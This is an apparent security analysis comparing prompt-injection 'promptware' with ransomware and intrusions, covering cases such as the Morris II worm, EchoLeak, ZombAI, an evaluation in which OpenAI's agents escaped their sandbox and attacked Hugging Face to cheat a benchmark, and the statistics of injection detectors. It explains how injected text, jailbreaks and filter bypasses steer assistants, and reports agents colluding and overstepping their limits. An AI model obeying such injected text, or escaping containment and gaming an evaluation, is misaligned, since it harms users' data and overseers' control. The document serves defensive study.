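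The victim's agent counts as hijacked because it is working for the attacker, but the attack does not rely on the usual confusion between instructions and data. The malware runs under the victim's account and starts the tool as the victim would, so the prompt arrives as a user's request. Training a model to distrust text in documents would not help. The attacker gains less than in the email example, because the malware can already read the victim's files. The main benefit is that the malware's author does not need to write a good search program, though a tool connected to company services could reach further than the malware alone.

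Such methods may already be fairly common. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, quoted in Security Boulevard, says that in 2025 attackers exploited legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations by "injecting malicious prompts" to produce commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. That count could include attacks by malware like QuietVault as well as text planted in web pages, so it does not show that indirect prompt injection alone reached 90 organisations.

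The article *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) dismissed the malware in Google's report as broken and easy to detect, and accused AI companies of exaggerating the threat. The malware may well be easy to detect, but the claim that it doesn't work is harder to accept for PromptSteal and QuietVault, since Google saw attackers using both in real operations. That use alone doesn't show how much the malware stole.

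Criminals also rent out services that include models. Check Point Research describes a service called EvilTokens, which uses fake document pages to steal Microsoft login tokens. One model then reads up to 5,000 of the victim's emails and extracts account numbers and payment deadlines. A larger model drafts fraudulent payment requests in the victim's writing style. The seller uses a built-in jailbreak to tell the models that they are working for an authorised security team, and customers never have to write or see it. Criminals committed this kind of fraud before, but they had to read the emails themselves.

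### Malware that addresses the analyst's model

Security companies increasingly use language models to examine suspicious files, and some malware now contains text written for those models to read. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, a study for Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) traced the practice through four malware families and 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

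The earliest, FruitShell, is a reverse shell, a script that makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker and accept commands. A comment at the top, addressed to AI tools, falsely states that the file only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so this one matters only if an analysis tool includes it when asking a model whether the file is dangerous. Over the next 15 months, the same comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four attackers.

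This is indirect prompt injection against the defender's tool. The comment would do nothing on its own, and is layered onto a script that would work as malware without it.

Fetterman found that the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That would be a serious failure rate for a tool whose verdict nobody checks, but a human analyst or an EDR alert on the outgoing connection could still catch the script. Fetterman argues that the technique is always detectable because the text has to be in plain language. A defender can find the text, but a search for known phrases would miss reworded versions. The study's more reliable advice is to build analysis tools that treat everything inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

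### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, probably the largest theft of its kind. The FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group. The intrusion lasted more than four months, and an AI tool appears in one step of it. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) gives the sequence from Binance's own report:

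1. In June, an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software on Macs. Binance caught it, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned the names of colleagues.
2. In September, a fake employer interviewed a second engineer and set a coding test. The engineer ran the test on a company computer, and it contained malware that Binance's endpoint protection did not detect.
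3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to gain control over the first engineer and a third.
4. The first engineer's computer held a token for deploying software. On 29 October, the attackers used stolen credentials to log in to the third engineer's computer, deployed their own program and reached the service that signs Binance's transactions.

Accounts differ on the third step. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) and ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* report that the attackers took over the engineers' "wallets". Taking over their computers would fit the rest of the story better, since the attackers then used a token from one and logged in to the other.

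None of these accounts explains how the attackers misused the AI tool. The attackers may have prompted it to run commands on colleagues' machines, exploited an ordinary flaw in its software, or used the access that the second engineer already had. Only the first would be a prompt attack. All three would be lateral movement, and a tool that can reach several people's computers is useful to an intruder whether or not it contains a model.

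Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that no other step required a model. That matches the published sequence and suggests that prevention would have helped most before the attackers reached the tool. Segal recommends running a stranger's code on a disposable virtual machine, which would have stopped the September infection. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and their access controls.

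### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems by uploading a malicious dataset that made its servers run code. Over a weekend, the intruder collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters (groups of servers that work together). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them or who was running it.

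OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran them in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out through a server that supplied software packages, then looked for the answers online. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation".

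Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server. Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident with the evaluator METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face. Many agents already had the hidden answer but continued because they had read that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

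OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Agents had used the same server to reach the internet in May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the tests, and staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access. It repaired the server and resumed testing on 7 July, and the breach began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several signs. OpenAI accepts in its technical report that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

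This breach fits none of the four attacks, in each of which a model ends up serving an attacker's purpose. The agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had given them, by means that it had not authorised and did not stop. Nobody planted text to steer them, and nobody wrote a jailbreak, since OpenAI had lowered the safeguards itself. The malicious dataset exploited Hugging Face's software and no model had to read it, so it was not retrieval poisoning. Nobody had hijacked the agents, and OpenAI was not misusing them against Hugging Face. The failure was in the agents' behaviour and in OpenAI's training, containment and monitoring.

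One part of the incident does resemble prompt injection. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents posted on the board. In one case, an agent hesitated to take an action because it was unauthorised, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A person who wanted to take over such a group could have tried posting goals there too.

Whatever the cause, Hugging Face had an intruder to remove. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not, and recommends the usual limits on credentials. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, matched the stages of the breach to detection rules it already offered. Because Elastic chose the rules after the event, the match is weak evidence that they would have caught the breach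 in time. Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, whereas the cases in Check Point Research's report came to light through attackers' mistakes or the model providers' monitoring.

Hugging Face then tried to analyse the log with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own servers. The agents that carried out the attack had been running with many of their safeguards switched off.

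## A prompt attack beside ransomware and lateral movement

The Binance theft and the Hugging Face breach relied mostly on conventional techniques, so neither gives a clean comparison between prompt attacks and malware. Two cases from 2024 are closer to pure examples of each. One is a ransomware attack with no reported role for a language model, and the other is a research worm made entirely of text.

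### From a stolen login to encrypted servers

Change Healthcare processes medical claims and payments for a large share of US hospitals and pharmacies. Andrew Witty, then chief executive of its owner, UnitedHealth Group, described the attack on the company to the US Congress in May 2024:

1. On 12 February 2024, intruders used stolen login details to enter a Citrix portal, which gives staff remote access to company desktops. The portal did not ask for a second proof of identity.
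2. Over the next nine days, they moved to other systems and copied data.
3. On 21 February, a group calling itself ALPHV or BlackCat ran ransomware that encrypted Change Healthcare's systems.
4. UnitedHealth disconnected the company's data centres to stop the ransomware from spreading, and paid a ransom of $22 million. It still had to rebuild much of Change Healthcare's technology.

Witty gave few details about the second step, lateral movement. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes it more fully, drawing on the Google-owned company's investigations of break-ins during 2025. Ransomware groups look for the systems that everything else depends on. Some exploit badly configured login certificates to create administrator accounts that still work after the company changes its passwords. They also target hypervisors, the software that runs many virtual servers on one physical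 machine. EDR software often can't run on a hypervisor, and an attacker who encrypts the hypervisor's storage disables all its virtual servers at once. If the backups are gone too, the victim has to pay the ransom or rebuild its systems.

The group that encrypts the files is often not the one that broke in. In 30% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attackers got in through an earlier compromise by someone else, twice the share in 2024. The median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher (2026) explains in *M-Trends 2026* that the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the original infection. The 22 seconds therefore reflect an arrangement between the groups, and the second group may not use its access until much later.

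### Morris II, a worm made of text

A worm is malware that copies itself to new machines. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built one that spreads through email assistants. They named it Morris II after the first internet worm, from 1988. The worm needs an assistant that saves incoming mail in a searchable store and uses what it finds there to write new emails.

The attacker sends one email that combines harmless text with three instructions. The first is a jailbreak, a role-play that gets the model to follow the other two. The second makes the model copy all the instructions into its reply, and the third makes it do something harmful, such as listing private details from the user's other emails. The assistant saves the email and does nothing more with it until the user asks for help with a message on a related subject. It then retrieves the attacker's email along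 with others, and the model writes a normal reply followed by the private details and a fresh copy of the instructions. When the user sends this reply, the recipient's assistant saves it and the cycle starts again.

Cohen and colleagues express this as a formula. G is the model, j the jailbreak, r the instruction to copy, m the harmful instruction and p the harmful output. The words *pre* and *suf* stand for any harmless text before and after, and ‖ joins pieces of text end to end:

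G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

Because j, r and m appear on both sides, the output can serve as the next input.

The tests used real emails made public after the energy company Enron collapsed. Cohen and colleagues gave each of 20 employees a mailbox of 100 emails, added the worm, and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write new messages, expand drafts and answer incoming mail, 3,000 times in all. When the model read 20 retrieved emails at a time, the worm was retrieved, copied itself exactly and leaked private data in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts. It succeeded less often when the assistant had only a subject line to search with.

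That rate depends heavily on mailbox size. The search chose 20 of about 100 emails, so a random email would have reached the model a fifth of the time. In a mailbox of 10,000, it would reach the model 0.2% of the time, and the attacker would need text that closely matched what the user often writes about. The choice of text can make a large difference. With 70% of the mailbox in the context, the search returned a version that opened with Wikipedia's description of Enron 77.1% of the time, and one that opened with a friendly greeting 19.5% of the time.

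The copying was more reliable than the retrieval. In a second test, Cohen and colleagues passed the worm through chains of 20 employees and placed it in the model's context at every step. It copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh step. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model read. At the end of the chain, the worm still succeeded around 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models tested are now about two years old, and their makers have since trained newer ones to resist such instructions.

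A user who reads the draft before sending it would see a block of strange instructions and a list of private details. An attacker can hide the instructions with invisible characters, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the leaked data would still be visible. In the first version of the study, they avoided this problem by using an assistant that forwarded emails automatically based on the model's output, so no one had to approve a draft. The prompt was in an image attached to the email.

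In the final version of *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen (2025) reports that each infected assistant infects 20 more within one to three days and calls this growth "super-linear". Brodt and colleagues, writing about the same worm, call its spread "sublinear". This is probably a slip, because if each of the 20 infected 20 more, growth would be faster than linear until the worm ran out of new contacts.

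All of these tests took place in a laboratory, on an application the researchers had written. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the study shows such a worm is feasible, but that nobody has observed one on public email systems. Later research has moved closer to real products. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes a worm that takes over agents and spreads through a production-scale network of them, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes one that uses saved files to cross between different agent programs without human action.

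### The two attacks compared

| | Ransomware intrusion | Morris II |
|---|---|---|
| What executes the payload | The computer's processor, which runs an encryption program | The assistant's model, which writes the payload into an email |
| What is left on disk | Encrypted files, the ransomware and the intruders' tools | Emails, and their entries in the search store |
| Where privileges come from | Stolen logins, then new administrator accounts | The assistant's existing access to its user's mail |
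| How it spreads | Intruders log in to more systems | Users send emails that contain a copy |
| Persistence | Extra accounts and backdoors | Stored emails, active only when a search returns them |
| Remote control | Operators direct the intrusion | None once the first email is sent |
| Whether outcomes repeat | Mostly | Only some of the time |
| Speed | Minutes to a second machine, often days to encryption | Depends on when users write emails |
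| Recovery | Rebuild systems and restore any surviving backups | Remove every copy of the text; leaked data stays leaked |

The intruders at Change Healthcare needed a program to encrypt the files, but many intruders never run one of their own. According to Dille (2026), 82% of the intrusions and other activity that the security company CrowdStrike detected in 2025 involved no malware, because attackers moved through trusted accounts and systems. Prompt attacks therefore differ from conventional intrusions in relying on a model to turn ordinary text into actions, rather than in lacking a malicious program.

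Morris II also leaves traces. Its text remains in both the sender's and the recipient's mailboxes, and an investigator who knows a distinctive phrase could search for it. Cohen and colleagues built a filter that also looks for copied text. It compares each draft with the emails the model read and warns the user if they overlap too much. It caught every copy of the worm in the main test and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of ordinary drafts. They did not test it against an attacker who knew about the filter and had the model reword each copy.

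The intruders at Change Healthcare started with one person's access and gained more privileges as they moved. A successful jailbreak removes a model's refusals but doesn't give it any new permissions. Morris II can read only what the assistant can read, and the email program sets the address, so the private details go to whoever the user is emailing. The attacker can embarrass people but will not normally receive the data. An agent with a command line would let an attacker do much more.

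CrowdStrike found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised system to another, which it calls breakout time. That was 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest case took 27 seconds. Morris II spreads only when someone writes an email with the assistant. At the 20% rate from the experiment, a person who writes 20 such emails a day would send about four copies.

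The two speeds measure different things. Breakout time covers movement inside one victim's network, usually by a person who must repeat the work at the next victim. A worm needs no operator and can spread from one company to another. This advantage comes from self-copying, not language models. WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself in 2017, could encrypt files without anyone directing it.

An encryption program does much the same thing every time it runs on the same kind of system. Morris II depends on what the search returns and what the model then writes, so the same email can steal data from one user and do nothing to another. Even when the worm does steal data, some of it can be wrong. When Cohen and colleagues had it collect email addresses, 26% of those it listed did not appear in the emails the model had read, and the figure rose to 37% when the model read 100 emails instead of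 ten. Some were guesses based on people's names. Such errors would make it harder for an extortionist to prove a theft.

**Recovery.** Encryption stops a company from working until it restores its systems. Morris II does not encrypt anything, and a company could stop it at once by switching off the assistant's search of stored mail. Staff would then have to delete the infected emails and their entries in the search store. They cannot delete the copies sent to other companies, and an outside contact could reintroduce the worm later. The model provider could help more than any one victim, because a model update or filter that defeats the jailbreak would protect every assistant that uses the model, though the attacker could respond with a new jailbreak.

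### Remote control through an assistant's memory

Unlike Morris II, some prompt attacks can receive new instructions. In an October 2024 demonstration, a note in ChatGPT's memory made it keep fetching instructions from GitHub. The security researcher Johann Rehberger called the attack ZombAI, and Brodt and colleagues describe it as the first case of command and control that works entirely through prompts.

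The method resembles the old technique of leaving malware's next command in a forum comment. The main difference is that malware can run in the background and check for commands on a timer, whereas an ordinary chat assistant acts only when someone uses it.

Only two of the 36 incidents and studies in *The Promptware Kill Chain* have this kind of remote control. The other is Reprompt, from January 2026, in which Microsoft Copilot kept fetching prompts from an attacker's server during a session. The attack needed only one click on a link.

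When attackers can run code through an agent, they have less reason to send orders through prompts. In another demonstration by Rehberger, named ZombAIs and dated October 2024, a web page got Claude's computer-use agent to run a program that connected the machine to a conventional control server. An attack on the coding agent Devin also ended with the installation of a remote-control tool, called Sliver. Such programs run whether or not anyone is using the agent. In AgentCorruption, the attack on Amazon's agent service, the attacker also stopped using prompts after getting working credentials.

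### The seven stages of promptware

Brodt and colleagues divide an attack by promptware, their name for malware-like prompts, into seven stages, modelled on the "kill chain" that the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011:

1. **Initial access:** the attacker's text reaches the context window through direct or indirect prompt injection.
2. **Privilege escalation:** a jailbreak gets the model past its refusals or the developer's restrictions.
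3. **Reconnaissance:** the prompt makes the model find out what tools, files and data the application has.
4. **Persistence:** the text survives in a document store or in the assistant's memory.
5. **Command and control:** the application fetches new instructions from the attacker.
6. **Lateral movement:** the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
7. **Actions on objective:** the attack does its harm, such as stealing data, moving money or running code.

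An attack can skip stages or combine them. Morris II covers five stages but not reconnaissance or command and control. Reconnaissance comes later than in the 2011 model, where intruders study a target before they break in. An attacker who puts a prompt on a web page may not know which application will read it, so the prompt has to gather that information after it arrives.

Brodt and colleagues argue that attacks have grown to cover more of the chain, but they give inconsistent figures for how many of their 36 cases reach at least four stages, with 21 in the abstract and 15 in the introduction. Counting the stages in their table of cases gives 22. Fifteen of those are from 2025 and January 2026, which probably explains the figure in the introduction.

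| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Five stages | Average number of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 (58%) | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 (71%) | 6 | 4.0 |

No case covers more than five stages. The average rose mostly between 2023 and 2024, from a starting point based on only three cases, and barely changed after that. Coverage grew partly because the applications changed, since an attack could not persist in an assistant's memory before assistants had one. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, and a demonstration with several stages attracts more attention than a simple one.

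Nearly all of the cases are demonstrations by researchers. The clearest exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet and lost $47,000 in November 2024, on the 482nd attempt to talk it into a transfer. But Freysa was a public game in which people paid to try. The abstract describes all 36 cases as affecting "production LLM systems", which is not true of Morris II. The table is good evidence of what attackers could do with widely used products, but it doesn't show that criminals have carried out attacks with this many stages.

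Some of the stages are also broader than their names suggest. Lateral movement normally means spreading to other machines or accounts, but in four of the 11 cases counted as lateral movement, an application used permissions it already had. In one, a hijacked Google Assistant opened Zoom on the same device.

### Does the comparison with malware hide the cause?

Kodem's *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem* (2026) reviews an earlier, five-stage version of the paper. It accepts the idea of a chain but calls the word "malware" imprecise, because a prompt is not an executable program and the damage depends on the application's permissions. A security team that thinks of malware may look for malicious text to block, when the underlying problem is an application that gives a model too much power and acts on whatever the model writes.

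Kodem argues that jailbreaking is a poor match for privilege escalation, the second stage, because many serious attacks need no jailbreak. Kodem sells software that enforces limits on what agents can do, so it has an interest in this view, but the table supports it. In three of the 22 cases with four or more stages, the entry under privilege escalation describes automatic behaviour by the application, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot combining an outsider's email with company files. Without that entry, each of these cases would have only three stages. The count of 22 therefore depends a good deal on judgement, and another analyst could easily arrive at 19.

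Brodt and colleagues can reply that they, like David C, trace the problem to the model's lack of a built-in boundary between instructions and data, which they say current technology cannot fix. Because they expect some injections to succeed, they advise developers to limit what happens next, for example by restricting the agent's tools. Kodem gives almost the same advice. The comparison with malware is also useful because it draws attention to whether an attack can persist and spread, which the phrase "prompt injection" leaves out.

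The remaining disagreement is over where the boundary should be. Kodem objects to the claim that no architectural boundary exists, because developers can build one around the model with ordinary code. The claim is right about the model, which has no reliable boundary, but Kodem is right that the program carrying out the model's tool calls can have one. In Morris II, the email program already sets a boundary by choosing the recipient.

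*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) uses the seven stages to describe how an attack proceeds, and analyses the prompt's text separately. That seems the most sensible use of the chain.

### What the breach reports count

Ransomware is much more common than prompt attacks in investigators' published figures. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers November 2024 to October 2025, found ransomware in 48% of all breaches. Attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, more than through any other route, including stolen passwords. Verizon's main findings include no figure for prompt attacks.

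In Verizon's report, the category that overtook stolen credentials was the exploitation of vulnerabilities, which includes attacks made without AI. The headline of Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* could suggest otherwise, but the article quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI's main effect so far is "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect".

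Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) classifies the investigations of 2025 in which it could tell how the intruders got in:

| Way in | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | 32% |
| Voice phishing | 11% |
| Earlier compromise by another group | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% |
| Compromised websites | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% |
| Insiders | 6% |
| Compromise of another company | 5% |
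| Other | 13% |

Mandiant names several less common methods, including SQL injection, but not prompt injection. Kutscher mentions prompt injection only as a technique that Mandiant's testers use against clients. He also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI.

IBM (2026) reports that about one in five breached organisations had suffered an attack on their AI models or applications, and that prompt injection was among the most expensive kinds. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026), IBM studied 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, so one in five would be about 120. IBM's category includes other attacks on AI, such as attempts to reconstruct a model's training data. Most of the affected organisations (92%) lacked proper access controls for their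 AI systems, so some of the breaches may have involved an application that anyone could open.

Mandiant's figures for entry routes would also leave out prompt attacks later in an intrusion, such as QuietVault's prompts to AI tools on computers it had already infected. The reports would miss unrecognised prompt attacks as well, since an investigator may need a record of the model's input to tell a hijacked assistant from an employee who sent the wrong file. Even so, hidden cases would have to be extremely numerous for prompt attacks to come close to ransomware. Verizon's and Mandiant's figures stop in late 2025, before most of the agent attacks of 2026, so next year's reports will better show whether the gap is closing.

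## Why the payloads look like ordinary traffic

Investigators may also miss prompt attacks because a hijacked assistant leaves much the same records as an employee at work. If this is true of prompt attacks in general, keeping more records will not solve it. The argument that it is true in general has four premises:

1. The payload is ordinary language, and it arrives through a channel the company permits, such as email.
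2. No syntax marks it as an instruction.
3. Whether it is malicious depends on who wrote it and for whom.
4. The actions that follow come from an approved program with valid credentials.

If all four hold, a security tool that examines one message, file or connection at a time has little evidence of an attack. EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers published in June 2025, is a good test because it involves all four.

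### EchoLeak

Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use it, but anyone can send them an email. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, found that one email could make Copilot leak information from its context window. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes the attack as a chain:

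1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like business instructions to the recipient and never mentions AI. Microsoft ran a classifier to stop injections before they reached the model, and this email got past it.
2. The email sits in the mailbox until a search returns it. To make that likelier, the researchers wrote one long email with many sections. Each section had a heading on a subject that staff often ask about, such as leave or onboarding, and repeated the instructions. Once the system had split the email into passages, these matched a wide range of questions.
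3. The employee asks Copilot about one of those subjects. Copilot retrieves part of the email along with internal documents. The model follows the email's instructions, picks out the most sensitive information in its context and builds a web address that contains it.
4. The model puts this address into its reply as the location of an image. Copilot removed outside links written in the usual way but missed a less common way of writing them.
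5. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Copilot's page accepted images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The service contacted the attacker's server and so delivered the data.

The email also asked its "recipient" never to refer to it, so Copilot did not list it as a source.

Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee only has to ask Copilot a suitable question. *Trust No AI* describes an earlier attack on Copilot that also began with an email but needed the employee to click a link. Microsoft fixed that one in July 2024. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of data thefts that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products.

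Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. It worked on a real product, Microsoft's Copilot, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer and fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025. Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 at the time, and a current model might not follow the email's instructions. Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*).

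Several defences had a chance to notice the attack:

| Defence | What it could see | What might have looked odd |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | The whole email, which was plain text with no malware attached | The same instructions repeated under many headings |
| Injection classifier | The email's text, before the model read it | A request to collect sensitive information |
| Copilot's link and image filters | The finished reply | Company data inside a web address |
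| EDR on the employee's computer | A connection to a Microsoft service | Almost nothing |

EDR had the least chance of detecting the attack. The search and the model's processing ran on Microsoft's servers, so the employee's computer started no new program and opened no unusual file. It loaded an image through a Microsoft address, which is routine for an office computer.

ShadowLeak, a similar attack in 2025, left even less for EDR to record. A crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from the user's Gmail and visit the attacker's web address. The request came from the provider's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or computer logs.

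Microsoft's servers, by contrast, handled the email, the retrieved passages, the reply and the final request. The attack looked ordinary mainly to the customer, who could see only its beginning and end. Ravia knew of no setting a customer's administrator could have changed to prevent it.

### Ordinary language in a permitted channel

Mail filters look for malicious attachments, links to known bad sites and forged senders, but a prompt injection needs none of these. Microsoft (2025) notes in an account of its own defences that even a plain text file can carry one.

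Ordinary language can still be conspicuous. Most of the injections that researchers have found on the public web are variations on a few dozen templates, so a list of known phrases would catch them easily. White type and invisible characters are also easy for a program to detect. David C is wary of phrase lists because an attacker can reword a sentence in endless ways. A list would not have stopped EchoLeak, which avoided the usual phrases.

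Careful attackers' payloads therefore look like ordinary traffic, but such attackers seem to be rare so far. A company that expects only crude attacks can catch many of them with simple pattern matching.

### Instructions without a syntax

A Windows program begins with a recognisable header, and a script must follow its language's grammar, so a scanner can identify code before deciding whether it is harmful. An injected instruction is written in ordinary English, and a filter that blocked every instruction would also block routine office emails such as "Send me the signed contracts by Friday".

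Influence on the model's output is not a reliable sign of an attack either. Microsoft notes that developers put text into a model's input so that it can influence the output, and that in many cases this influence is harmless. It describes detecting indirect injections with certainty as an open research problem. In practice, defenders use classifiers that score each text and flag those above a threshold.

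These classifiers often mistake harmless text that resembles an attack for a real one. Shire and Kim (2026) trained and tested several in *PIDS-Bench*. One had an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, above 0.98 out of 1 on text from the same source as its training data. On harmless security-related text from public collections, it raised a false alarm about a third of the time. No threshold gave any of the detectors they trained both an F1 of at least 0.95 and false alarms on 10% or less of this text.

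The researchers also added harmless look-alikes to the training data. This nearly eliminated false alarms on look-alikes they had prepared themselves, but most false alarms on the public text remained. They had chosen the public text to provoke false alarms, so the false-alarm rate of a third is not an estimate for an ordinary mailbox. It may be closer to what a security team would see, since a security team's emails routinely quote attacks.

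*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a lower rate for a system that combined several defences. The system wrongly flagged or filtered 5.7% of harmless retrieved passages. Most of these contained instruction-like language, as in technical documentation describing system commands, which is common in IT department wikis.

### How many alarms are real

Even a much lower rate of false alarms can overwhelm a security team. Suppose a large company's assistants read a million documents a day and ten of them are poisoned, a rate close to the eight pages per million that Khodayari and colleagues found to contain injections on the public web. If the company's detector catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

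- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

Analysts would have to check about a thousand alarms to find one poisoned document. If the detector's false alarm rate were 0.01% instead, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day, and roughly one alarm in twelve would be real.

| Harmless documents flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
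|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.5 | 49% |

The false alarm rate matters far more than the share of poisoned documents caught, because harmless documents greatly outnumber poisoned ones. Catching every poisoned document would add an average of only one real alarm every two days.

People tend to overlook how rare a condition is when they interpret a positive test, a mistake statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the idea to computer security. It begins with a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

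Axelsson then imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each affect ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of intrusions at that same false alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%. Axelsson also cited studies of power station and factory operators suggesting that they stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

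The problem is therefore much older than language models and affects any detector that looks for rare events in a large flow of data. Signature scanning mostly avoids it, because a harmless file almost never has the same hash as known malware. Injections have no equivalent fingerprint, because an attacker can easily reword them.

The result depends on the assumptions. If 1,000 of the million documents were poisoned, nearly 9% of the alarms from the 1% detector would be real. A company could also drop flagged documents automatically, so nobody has to read the alarms. That might be acceptable for a file search with many similar documents, but it is worse for an agent that needs every result. If a task involves 20 tool results and the detector wrongly blocks 1% of them at random, about 18% of tasks will lose at least one.

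Combining two checks can reduce false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will flag only 0.01%. For example, a company might raise an alarm only when a suspicious document is followed by an attempt to send data out. But the mistakes are unlikely to be entirely unrelated, since an employee who receives instructions from a customer will often send a document back.

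The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related security alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 5.8% of them were genuine risks. These figures cover all AI-related alerts, so the share of genuine risks among prompt injection alerts could be quite different.

### Tests of injection detectors

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 detectors on the kind of text that agents read. The text came from two benchmarks of simulated agent tasks: AgentDojo, which Choi and colleagues also used, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls without a model to produce results known to be harmless, then planted attacks in the data and replayed the calls. Any result that differed from the clean version counted as poisoned.

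The table shows six of the detectors. The first two columns use each detector's normal threshold. For the other three columns, Liu adjusted the threshold until the detector flagged 1% of the harmless text in that benchmark. BIPIA is an older kind of test, with instructions planted in emails, tables and programming answers.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
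|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
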